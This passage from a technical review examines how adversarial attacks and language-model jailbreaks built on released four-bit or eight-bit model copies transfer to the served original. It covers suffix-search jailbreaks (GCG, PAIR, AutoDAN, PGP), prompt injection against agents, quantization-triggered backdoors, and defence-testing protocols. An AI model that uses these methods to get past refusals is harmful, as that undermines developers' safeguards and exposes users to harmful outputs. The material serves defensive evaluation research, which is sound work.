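Retraining might make the copy a better source of transferable attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on adversarially trained models transfer better, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) lists better training of the source model as one way to improve transfer. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested ten CIFAR-10 models of varying robustness and found no clear link between a source's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and with only ten models, even a correlation of 0.5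 could be due to chance. A company should therefore include adversarially trained copies in its tests.

An attacker could also imitate the defence by attacking the released copy, training a high-precision version of it on those attacks, and making new attacks against that version. Nasr and colleagues give this as one reason for dropping adversarial training. The imitation would differ from the served model because of random choices during training and any private data, but it would start from nearly the same weights and train on similar attacks. If the two models were similar enough, attacks made against the imitation would work almost as well on the served model as attacks made against it directly. The company could also train the served model on attacks made against such imitations, but the attacker could then imitate that training too.

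PubDef is also vulnerable to attackers who query the served model repeatedly. With an eight-bit copy as a guide, Hong and colleagues needed an average of 14 queries to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, and succeeded every time. Without the copy, they averaged 3,047 queries and succeeded on 28% of images. A 1,000-query attack that used no copy reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Adding a little random noise to each input raised PubDef's figure to 75.6% but lowered its clean accuracy by 3.5 points. A company that relies on PubDef would therefore also need to limit or disrupt repeated queries.

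### Other people's copies and later releases

Anyone who downloads an eight-bit copy can round it further, fine-tune it and share the result. The company can't collect every version, but it can make likely ones from the same file. PubDef's results suggest that the defense should cover each kind of training rather than each file. Another rounding of the same weights may add little, but a copy that a third party trained adversarially could act like a kind of training the defense had left out.

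When the company trains its next served model, it should keep the stored attacks from earlier copies in the training data, or old weaknesses may return. Training on attacks from more sources need not lower clean accuracy much. When Sitawarin and colleagues went from four sources to 24 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about one point and accuracy under attack rose by about one point.

With a separate filter, the company could avoid retraining every served model. *MAPE* (2026) trains a network on attacks from several sources to remove harmful changes from an image before the classifier sees it. The same filter worked with two very different classifiers, VGG-19 and a vision transformer, without being retrained for either. The company might still have to update the filter when a new copy made new attacks possible.

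Users will eventually want a low-precision copy of the improved model. The company could release copies only of versions it has stopped serving, keeping the public copy one hardening step behind. Attackers would then have no copy of the current model, but users would have to accept an older one. Each replacement would also need to differ enough from its predecessor that attacks developed on the old copy don't work on the new model, and Hong and colleagues' 200 passes of ordinary fine-tuning were not enough to stop ten-step attacks.

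## Language models released in four-bit and eight-bit form

Almost all the experiments described so far used image classifiers, but low-bit copies are especially common for language models. The main attack on language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary writing, such as a role-play scenario. Others add a suffix, a short string that a program finds by searching for the text most likely to make the model comply.

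No published study appears to have made jailbreaks on a four-bit or eight-bit language model and measured how often they work on the 16-bit original. In the closest experiments, researchers looked for attacks that work at only one precision, tested attacks made on the original against the quantized copy, or tested transfer between other closely related models.

### A suffix aimed only at the four-bit version

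In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They searched for one suffix that would make a four-bit version comply with many harmful requests while the 16-bit version kept refusing. They used 24 requests for the search and 426 others for the test.

Two automatic judges scored the replies. One was a language model trained to decide whether a reply essentially fulfilled the request. The other looked for typical refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as compliance.

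| Judge | Suffix added | 16-bit compliance | 4-bit compliance | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 35.92% | 44.13% | 8.22 |
| Language model | Yes | 32.63% | 46.24% | 13.62 |
| Refusal phrases | No | 38.26% | 46.24% | 7.98 |
| Refusal phrases | Yes | 44.60% | 80.05% | 35.45 |

The suffix widened the compliance gap between the four-bit and 16-bit models by 5.4 points, or 23 of the 426 requests, as scored by the language-model judge. Most of the change came from the 16-bit original, which complied with 14 fewer requests than before, while the four-bit model complied with nine more.

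The effect was much larger under the cruder judge because the search rewarded only an agreeable opening. On 64 of the test requests, the suffix raised the number of replies at four-bit precision that began with "Sure" from 2 to 37. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that many such replies sounded compliant but contained little harmful information.

Chance could explain part of the 5.4 points. If the four compliance rates came from independent samples, the change in the gap would typically vary by nearly five points from one test to the next. Using the same requests each time reduces this variation, but by an unknown amount. Tiny numerical differences can also change a reply. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two 16-bit number formats, with the model always choosing the most likely next word-piece. The outputs differed on 64% to 70% of programming prompts and 59%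 of maths prompts, but always agreed at 32 bits.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested only the Qwen3 family and did not look for suffixes that affect only the full 16-bit model. Their search also penalised any suffix that worked on the 16-bit model, so the result can't show how often ordinary jailbreaks transfer from low precision to high. Attacks that work at one precision but not another can exist even when many ordinary attacks work at both, as Hao and colleagues found with image classifiers.

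*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for individual prompts on which two precisions of a model disagree. The search needs the weights of both versions, which an attacker with only the released copy doesn't have. The main risk is therefore to people who use the four-bit model after someone has tested only the 16-bit one. Even between two 16-bit formats, the search's success depended on the direction, at 92% one way and 72% the other for Mistral-7B. Random switching between precisions relies on such disagreements, but it would help against ordinary attacks only if the change in precision affected those attacks too.

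### Attacks sent from the original to a rounded copy

In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) measured how well attacks transfer from high-precision models to low-precision ones. They used Vicuna 13B, an older open model, and copies of it quantized with AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods for rounding a trained model's weights. Their test set had 56 harmful requests, covering seven topics at eight levels of severity.

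The table gives success rates as judged by people. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request in response to the target's answers, AutoDAN evolves the wording by trial and error, and GCG uses gradients to find a suffix.

| Attack | Original, direct | AWQ copy, direct | Original → AWQ copy | Original → GPTQ copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| PAIR | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
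| AutoDAN | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 48.2% |

The role-play prompts worked equally well on the original and the AWQ copy because they were not fitted to either model. On the AWQ copy, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks made on the original succeeded about 77% as often as direct attacks, and GCG attacks 65% as often. GCG fits its suffix most closely to one model's weights, which may be why its attacks transferred least well. *CTCC* (2025) similarly reports that prompts optimised to identify a particular model by its answers became less reliable when the model was rounded to four bits.

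With 56 requests, a ten-point difference is only about six requests. The automatic judge's results for GCG also contradict the human judge's. The automatic judge rated 62.5% of the AWQ copy's replies to transferred attacks as fully compliant, but only 26.8% of its replies to direct attacks.

These results don't settle whether a quantized model is easier to attack. The AWQ copy complied with 44.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 33.9% for the original, but it resisted GCG better. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found that quantized models for writing code often withstood adversarial prompts better than their originals. If the copy is harder to attack than the original, attacks strong enough to succeed on the copy may transfer well to the original.

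### Attacks that survive fine-tuning

Developers make a fine-tuned model by training an existing model further for a particular job. Like rounding, this changes the original model's weights. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has a public chat model and wants to jailbreak private versions fine-tuned from it, but cannot query them.

They fine-tuned eight public models on five datasets each and tested attacks with 100 harmful requests. The table gives average success rates against the fine-tuned versions of four of these models. PGP is the attack Tan and colleagues developed for this situation.

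| Public model | GCG, made on the fine-tuned version | GCG, made on the public model | PGP, made on the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |

Across all eight models, GCG attacks made on the public version succeeded 32% to 56% as often as those made directly on the target. PGP did much better because it favours prompts that a classifier predicts will still work after fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues made several fine-tuned stand-ins, recorded which attacks still worked on them, and trained a simple classifier of this kind to predict the results from the public model's internal activations. On fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B left out of its training, the classifier was right about 75% of the time or more when it used the deeper layers.

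Tan and colleagues also rounded the fine-tuned targets. PGP's average success across the eight models was 73.5% at four bits, 76.3% at eight and 75.1% at 16. Rounding the target had almost no effect, whereas it had clearly weakened the transferred attacks in *HarmLevelBench*. Prompts chosen to keep working after fine-tuning probably also work despite the numerical changes from rounding. If so, precision may matter just as little when the attacker starts from the rounded copy, but Tan and colleagues did not test that direction.

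*Snare* (2026) found much weaker transfer between base models and versions adapted with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, but PGP succeeded on 66% to 85% of requests against LoRA versions. *Snare* tested suffixes optimised for one model, so the difference may come from how hard the attacker tried to make the attack transfer.

Someone who only wants a harmful answer may be able to get it from the released copy without attacking the served model. The served model is a more valuable target when it runs as an agent that can read private files or send messages. An attacker can then try prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes made on Qwen3-4B against larger models. The suffixes succeeded 24% to 30% of the time against Qwen3-235B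 but less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, but the gap between related and unrelated models is large. A rounded copy is much more similar to its original than Qwen3-4B is to Qwen3-235B.

### Why jailbreaks transfer between related models

A text attack changes the input, which every model receives in the same form. An attack on a model's internal activations depends on how that particular model arranges them. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show the difference with two networks that always give the same answer:

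f(x) = w · φ(x) and f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = f(x)

Here φ(x) is the first network's internal representation of input x, w is the list of weights that turns it into an output, and Q is an invertible matrix that rearranges the representation. Any change to x changes both networks' outputs identically, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly. Adding a change δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), and these two amounts can be completely different.

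If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, about √(2/(πH)) of the attack's effect typically remains. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and this remainder is as likely to reduce the harm as to increase it.

Rounding weights introduces errors but doesn't rotate the whole representation, so even attacks on activations might transfer from a low-bit copy to the original. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a related result with pruning. Its method removes some of a language model's internal units, finds harmful changes to the smaller model's activations, and applies them to the full model during training, where they transfer well. An outsider can't alter a served model's activations, but a company might be able to use a low-bit copy in the same way to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training.

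Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each model and scored ten replies to every prompt. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations. The similarity is the number of neighbour links the models share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two models share 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

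No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The transfer score measures how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another, not the share of attacks that transfer. A jailbreak counted as successful if any of the ten replies was harmful enough, which makes success more likely than in a test with one reply.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at the activations linked to refusing. They averaged a model's activations on harmful prompts and subtracted the average on harmless ones. The result, v, is called the refusal direction. A suffix's push away from refusal is

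push = a · v − a′ · v

where a and a′ are the activations without and with the suffix. After making 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, they found that those with a larger push were more likely to transfer, both to other requests and to other models.

Suppose a request scores 10 along this direction in a four-bit copy and 12 in the original, and both models refuse when the score is above 5. A suffix that lowers both scores by 6 succeeds on the copy, where the score drops to 4, but fails on the original, where it drops only to 6. A suffix that lowers both scores by 8 succeeds on both models. This fits Ball and colleagues' observation that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen did to Llama.

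### Whether a more faithful copy helps the attacker

Rounding can weaken a model's refusals, and how much depends on the method. Before adding any suffix, Agnihotri and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 300 requests from each of two safety tests. The table shows the share of requests each version complied with. The rates for harmful requests are lower than in the suffix test, which used a different judge and prompt format.

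| Version | Harmful requests | Requests to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 19.0% | 53.7% |

The small differences may be noise, since Agnihotri and colleagues did not repeat the tests. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, plain four-bit rounding raised compliance with harmful requests from 57% to 78%, but 42% of the replies had become repetitive nonsense. A judge can mistake such a reply for compliance because it contains no refusal.

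Some methods, such as Q-resafe, try to preserve a model's safety behaviour when the model is quantized. *Hidden Reliability Risks* suggests including quantization in the training that teaches a model to refuse. Both approaches could make the quantized copy safer for its users.

The same improvement could make the copy a better source of attacks. If the copy refuses as strongly as the served original, prompts that get past its refusals are more likely to work on the original too. A copy with weaker refusals is easier to attack, but some of the prompts that work on it will fail on the original.

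Making a copy resemble its original more closely in general could have a similar effect. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In the largest of three tests, this raised the models' similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks made on the imitator transferred better to the other model, even though the imitator had never seen that model's answers to harmful requests. Quantization-aware training often has the copy imitate the original's outputs in much the same way.

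Models that are already similar may have little room to become more so. Angell and colleagues found that training one model to imitate another in the same family hardly changed their similarity. An eight-bit copy is probably already very similar to the high-precision model, so extra work on the copy's safety might add little to an attacker's success. A badly damaged four-bit copy has more room to become a better source of transferable attacks.

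Releasing a less safe copy would be a poor way to protect the served model. The copy's users would be less safe, and an attacker could make up for its weaker refusals by continuing to strengthen a prompt after it first succeeds.

### Rearranging the weights without changing the answers

Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard, in which a developer secretly changes a public model's weights before fine-tuning it. The developer reorders the internal units of each layer, multiplies some attention weights by random factors, and divides the matching weights by the same factors. These changes leave the model's answers exactly the same. In fine-tuned models from four families, the defence lowered the PGP attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

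The size of this effect is surprising because, by Gupta and colleagues' argument, a text attack works equally well on the public model and the rearranged one, which compute the same function. Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning. Reordering the units shouldn't affect fine-tuning, since training treats a unit the same way wherever it sits. Rescaling can, because a training step of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. Tan and colleagues did not test reordering and rescaling separately.

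Rearranging the weights of a finished 16-bit model would give it no protection from text attacks developed on its low-bit copy. A company would also have to fine-tune the rearranged model and then avoid releasing a rounded copy of the result.

Rescaling can also make a model hard to quantize. *Towards Quantization-Adversarial Reparameterizations* (Ma, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) describes three ways to rewrite a language model's weights so that it works normally at 16 bits but fails after standard rounding. This is meant to stop third parties from making low-bit versions in which safety training no longer works. One technique amplifies rounding errors, another adds values that cancel only at high precision, and the third causes errors in the scales that quantization relies on.

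For example, suppose two weights, 0.3 and 0.5, feed different internal units and share one rounding step. With four bits, the largest positive integer is 7, so a step of 0.5/7, or about 0.071, covers both. The first weight becomes 0.286, close to its original value. Multiplying the second weight by 128 and dividing the next layer's matching weights by 128 leaves the model's answers unchanged at 16 bits, because floating-point numbers can store this rescaling without losing digits. But the step must grow to 64/7, or about 9.1, so the 0.3 rounds to zero.

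Ma's rewritten models behaved much as before at 16 bits, but their scores on an easy arithmetic test collapsed after rounding. Rounding ordinary models in the same way did not cause this collapse. The rewriting takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor and needs no training. An opponent who recognises the rescaling might be able to reverse it before rounding. Nagel and colleagues describe a routine step that evens out the ranges of successive layers, and this step would undo the rescaling in the example above.

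This approach doesn't protect a served model from attacks developed on a quantized copy, because only someone who already has the 16-bit weights can make that copy, and that person can attack the served model directly. It could still protect users of unofficial copies from safety failures caused by rounding. Attackers can also exploit a model's sensitivity to rounding by planting harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization, as Dong, Li and Guo did in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (2025).

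### Models with no high-precision original

Some developers prepare a model for low precision during training and release it only in that form. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its gpt-oss models, which store most of their weights in a four-bit format. This training usually keeps a higher-precision set of weights and rounds them at each step, but the developer may never serve the unrounded version.

If the company serves the same low-bit model that it releases, attackers have a copy of the target and don't need their attacks to transfer. Google was in this situation with Magika, Gmail's file classifier. If the company serves a related but separately trained model, fewer attacks on the released model are likely to work on it. The attack suffixes that transferred from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-235B suggest that some still would.

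Other companies may convert a low-bit release to 16 bits, fine-tune it and serve the result. The conversion barely changes the model, but fine-tuning then produces a high-precision model derived from a public four-bit one. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could use the public model to find jailbreaks that work on many of these services, including ones that have not launched yet.

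## Testing these defences

A defence can appear to stop attacks from transferring when the test attacks were too weak. This mistake is easy to make with quantized networks because rounding makes the gradients that most attacks follow unreliable. If an attack built on a low-precision copy fails on the served model, the served model may have resisted it, or the attack may have been poor from the start, in which case a more skilled attacker could succeed.

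### Flat steps and sudden jumps

Bernhard and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019 when they attacked their CIFAR-10 networks directly. The table shows each network's accuracy on clean images and under two of the attacks.

| Network | Clean | ZOO | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 89% | 0% | 3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 88% | 73% | 5% |
| 3-bit weights and activations | 88% | 76% | 9% |
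| 2-bit weights and activations | 87% | 83% | 6% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79% | 56% | 11% |
| 2-bit weights only | 88% | 0% | 6% |

Judged by ZOO alone, the network with two-bit weights and activations looks almost immune. The Carlini-Wagner attack cut its accuracy to 6%. ZOO differs from it mainly in estimating the slope, which it does by moving one pixel up and down by a small amount h and comparing the outputs g:

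slope ≈ (g(x + h) − g(x − h)) / 2h

Suppose h is 0.001 and the output is the pixel's value rounded to two bits, so it can only be 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. At a pixel value of 0.4, both test values round to 0.333, so the estimated slope is zero. At 0.4995, one test value rounds to 0.333 and the other to 0.667, so the estimate is 0.333/0.002, or about 167. Without rounding, the slope would be 1 in both places.

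The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this problem by using the straight-through estimator. ZOO works when only the weights are quantized to two bits, because the output then changes gradually with the input.

A gradient-free attack is therefore not a reliable check for gradient masking by itself. SPSA also needs no gradients, but it reduced the two-bit network's accuracy to 0%. Bernhard and colleagues think SPSA copes better with a jagged output because of how it estimates the slope.

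Masking can also distort measurements of transfer. The perturbations in ZOO's successful attacks on the two-bit network had an average length of only 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Perturbations that small would be unlikely to fool the 32-bit network, so a transfer test that relied on ZOO could make that network look safe from an attacker who has the two-bit copy.

### Networks that are too confident

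Gradients can also vanish when a network's predictions are very confident. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studied CIFAR-10 classifiers with one-bit weights. One, a VGG-16 that also had one-bit activations, kept 78% accuracy against a standard 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. Restarting the attack from 20 random points lowered this to 59%, which still looks like strong protection.

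A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient an attacker follows is

gradient = (p − y) × J

where p is the list of probabilities, y is the correct answer written as a list (1 for the right class and 0 for the others), and J describes how the scores change with the input. If the network gives the right class a probability of almost 1, then p − y is almost zero, and so is the gradient.

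Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the scores by a positive number β before computing the probabilities. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers don't change, but the gradient becomes useful again. If two classes have scores of 200 and 0, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as zero. With β = 0.02, the scores become 4 and 0, and the wrong class has a probability of 1.8%.

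With rescaling, the same 20-step attack cut the VGG-16's accuracy from 78% to almost zero. However, a small β also shrinks J's contribution. Fixing β at 0.1 made the attack weaker against an adversarially trained full-precision network, which kept 61% accuracy instead of 49%. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore calculate β from the network's behaviour.

Gupta and Ajanthan found gradient masking even when only the weights had one bit, whereas Bernhard and colleagues found none in such networks. This may be because Gupta and Ajanthan rounded every layer, while Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers at full precision. Gupta and Ajanthan also report no masking in ImageNet networks that had full-precision first and last layers and extra scaling factors. Even if one low-bit copy has usable gradients, a tester can't assume that another will.

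Rescaling also strengthened the one-step attack on ordinary full-precision networks, cutting a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 21.6% to about 6%. Anyone with a copy can rescale its scores, so a test of transfer from very low-bit copies should include this step.

### Eight-bit networks on microcontrollers

Masking can affect eight-bit networks too. *David and Goliath* tested networks built for microcontrollers, the small processors inside sensors and household devices. Its eight-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, made by rounding a trained 32-bit network, was 87.5% accurate on clean images. The table gives its accuracy under two attacks, each made in two ways.

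| Attack | Made on the 8-bit network | Made on the 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, with a limit per pixel | 82.3% | 29.9% |

An attack made directly on a network should normally work at least as well as one transferred from another network. Here the transferred attacks worked far better, so the direct attacks must have been missing input changes that would have fooled the target. The researchers estimated the networks' gradients by making small changes to the inputs and found that 70% of the gradient entries were zero at 32 bits and 88% at eight bits.

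Transfer was measured only from high precision to low. Testing from the eight-bit network to the 32-bit one with ZOO or Square Attack would probably have shown little transfer. But an attacker with the eight-bit file could convert its weights to 32 bits and compute ordinary gradients instead.

*David and Goliath* also reports a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network and those of both its 16-bit and 8-bit versions. It gives this as a reason for poor transfer. But rounding to 16 bits barely changes a network, and AutoAttack left the 32-bit and 8-bit networks with almost the same accuracy, 7.1% and 9.8%. Vanishing gradients in a very confident network might explain the zeros. Testers should check that gradients are large enough to compare before drawing conclusions from their cosine similarity.

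### Strong on the copy, weak on the target

An attack can fool the model it was crafted on almost every time and still be a poor test of transfer. *David and Goliath* tested several attacks crafted on the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Average length | 32-bit source | 8-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, shortest change | 0.08 | 0.0% | 75.7% |
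| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest change to any pixel | 0.26 | 0.0% | 5.6% |

A tester who used only the first two attacks would conclude that transfer was weak, while one who used only the last two would conclude that it was nearly complete. DeepFool and the first version of Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that fools the source model, so even a slight difference in the target model can make them fail.

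Whether an attack transfers depends on the search method as well as the size of the change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compared attacks on high-precision ImageNet classifiers with the same maximum pixel change of 16/255. Attacks made with the basic iterative method fooled the ResNet-50 they were made on 99.6% of the time, but a VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time. With GRA, a newer method, the rates were 97.5% and 84.6%. Testing a defence only against the basic method could therefore overstate its effect, because attacks that would have failed to transfer anyway would be counted as blocked by the defence.

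### What counts as a successful transfer

The same test can give very different success rates depending on which inputs the tester counts. Suppose a tester uses a copy of the model to make 1,000 adversarial inputs, and 600 of them fool the copy. Of those 600, 540 also fool the served model, as do 20 of the 400 that failed on the copy. The success rate against the served model is 90% if the tester counts only the inputs that fooled the copy, but 56% if the tester counts all 1,000.

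- Counting every input, the attack succeeds 560 times out of 1,000, or 56%.
- Counting only the inputs that fooled the copy, it succeeds 540 times out of 600, or 90%.

Both figures are useful. This attack works on 56% of inputs, but an attacker can test each input on the copy first and send only the 600 that worked, so nine in ten of those would succeed on the served model.

Now suppose a defence changes only the copy and masks its gradients. The same attack fools the copy 100 times, and 90 of those inputs also fool the served model, along with five others. Attacks that work on the copy still transfer 90% of the time, as often as before. The overall success rate falls from 56% to 9.5% only because the masked gradients make it harder to find attacks that fool the copy. An attacker who repairs the gradients could bring the rate back to 56%.

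Rehman and Shafique report a third measure, transfer efficiency, which is the accuracy lost to the transferred attack divided by the accuracy lost to a direct one. If the served model classified all 1,000 inputs correctly before the attack, and the transferred attack fools 560 of them while a direct attack would fool 700, the transfer efficiency is 0.56/0.70, or 80%. This shows how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has only the copy. But the ratio can stay the same even when a defence makes the model more robust. If robust training halved the damage from both attacks, to 280 and 350 inputs, the efficiency would still be 80%.

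Inputs that the served model already gets wrong can also distort the result. If it misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test inputs before the attack, an attack that does nothing appears to succeed 10% of the time. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) avoids this by counting only the fake images that the target detected before the attack. When testers compare a defended model with an undefended one, they should use inputs that both classify correctly, or the two success rates will be measured on different sets of inputs.

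### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR that year. Seven of them relied on making gradients hard to use. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
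- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The eight-bit microcontroller network shows the second sign, since attacks transferred from the 32-bit network did better than direct ones. A network can pass some checks and fail others. Gupta and Ajanthan's one-bit ResNet-18 passed the last check, because larger budgets helped the attacker, but failed the second, because attacks transferred from a full-precision network beat direct attacks.

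*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence that combined several networks and kept nearly 40% accuracy against an attack with a perturbation budget of 0.5. That budget allows an attacker to turn every pixel the same mid-grey, which makes all the images identical, so no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The designers took the falling accuracy as proof that gradient masking was absent. A corrected attack reduced accuracy to under 5% with a budget of only 0.031.

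### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed around how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues give a general method for attacking through any step that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real step when computing the model's answer and uses a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. The straight-through estimator is a simple case. When Athalye and colleagues removed the step from both calculations, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

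That advice is for attacks on the rounded network itself, and a served model with unrounded activations is a different target. In the earlier experiments with two-bit sources, attacks worked best when the activations alternated between rounded and unrounded. A tester should try rounded, unrounded and alternating activations.

*On Adaptive Attacks* re-examined 13 defences, including EMPIR, the mixed-precision voting system. Nearly all of their designers had tried adaptive attacks, but the new attacks cut every defence's accuracy well below the published figure. Some of the original tests had stopped too soon. One defence, which trained several networks to disagree, had a reported accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 after a ten-step attack with a budget of 0.01. The table shows how that accuracy changed as the researchers improved the attack.

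| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three tries per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several tries with that attack | 0% |

Every attack in the table already existed or needed only new settings.

The same has happened with language-model defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences add reminders or markers to keep a model on its user's task. Fixed prompts from a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while a search that revised its prompts based on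 earlier results succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online contest with over 500 entrants also got past them.

None of those 12 defences concerned precision, and the attackers worked on the defended models rather than on copies. The lesson still applies to a company that collects attacks made on its four-bit copy and checks that they no longer work on the served model, because passing this check shows only that the company has dealt with those particular attacks. *David and Goliath* has the same weakness in its tests of defences that clean up the image before the model processes it, because it uses attacked images made before the defences were added.

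For the defences against transfer from low to high precision, a tester could start with the following.

| Defence | What an informed attacker would do |
|---|---|
| Limiting error amplification | Rescale the copy's outputs if its gradients have become too small, and take more steps |
| Voting among precisions | Attack the average output of all the voters, using substitutes for any that are not public |
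| Random switching | Average over every precision at each step, and submit several different attacks |
| Training the precisions to differ | Look for changes that work at several bit-widths, and retrain the copy to undo the differences |
| Training on the copies' attacks | Retrain the copy before attacking it, and use methods that the training left out |

The published tests rarely go this far. TriQDef's designers, for instance, describe an attack across bit-widths but report no results from it.

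### A protocol for testing transfer from a copy

The tester needs two high-precision models that differ only in the defence, and low-precision copies of each. The tester should make the copies as a company would, usually by rounding the high-precision model's finished weights and perhaps retraining briefly. Separately trained low-bit networks are unsuitable because separate training weakens transfer even without rounding. If the defence changes how a company would make the copies, the test should include that change.

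A tester should use each quantized copy as both a source and a target of transferred attacks. If attacks from the copy fail on the original, but attacks from the original work on the copy, the tester should check the copy's gradients first. The tester also needs to attack every model directly to show how much damage is possible.

Rehman and Shafique's experiment is a good model for this part, although it tested no defence. They made eight-bit copies of trained 32-bit EEGNet networks, which are small brain-signal classifiers, and tested transfer in both directions using the same attack, with 20 steps and five random starts. The 32-bit networks had 22.8% accuracy under direct attack and 22.9% under attacks built on the eight-bit copies, a transfer efficiency of 99.7%. In a pilot test, accuracy was the same after attacks with 10, 20 and 50 steps, so more steps would probably not have strengthened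 the attack.

A full test would cover eight, four and two bits and more than one way of rounding to each. Dardini and colleagues found large differences between four-bit formats when they planted a flaw in a translation model. The flaw was designed to appear at eight bits, where it worked 84% of the time. It still worked 46% of the time in NF4, a four-bit format with unevenly spaced values, but only 5% of the time in two other four-bit formats. Ordinary adversarial examples may depend less on the format, but a result for one four-bit copy can't be assumed to hold for the others.

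The tester should also build attacks on substitutes with other architectures, such as the larger networks that Huckelberry and colleagues trained on an eight-bit device's outputs. An average over all the sources would understate the danger. If two sources each fool the served model on a different half of the inputs, an attacker with both can fool it on all of them. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer* also reports the worst case over every other detector in its collection.

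Defences should be compared under the same perturbation budget, and at several budgets, because the best source model for an attack can change with the budget. Using the same number of steps matters less. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, points out that an attacker cares about success within the computing time available, and that rankings by number of steps can mislead. It recommends running each attack until its success rate stops rising. Attacks on simulated low-bit networks may need more steps than attacks on smooth ones, so stopping both after ten steps could make the low-bit network look like a worse source than it is.

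Every retry should count as part of the attack. For a defence that switches precision at random, the tester should report the attack's success rate after, for example, one, ten and 100 submissions, and say whether the attacker resubmitted the same input or sent new ones.

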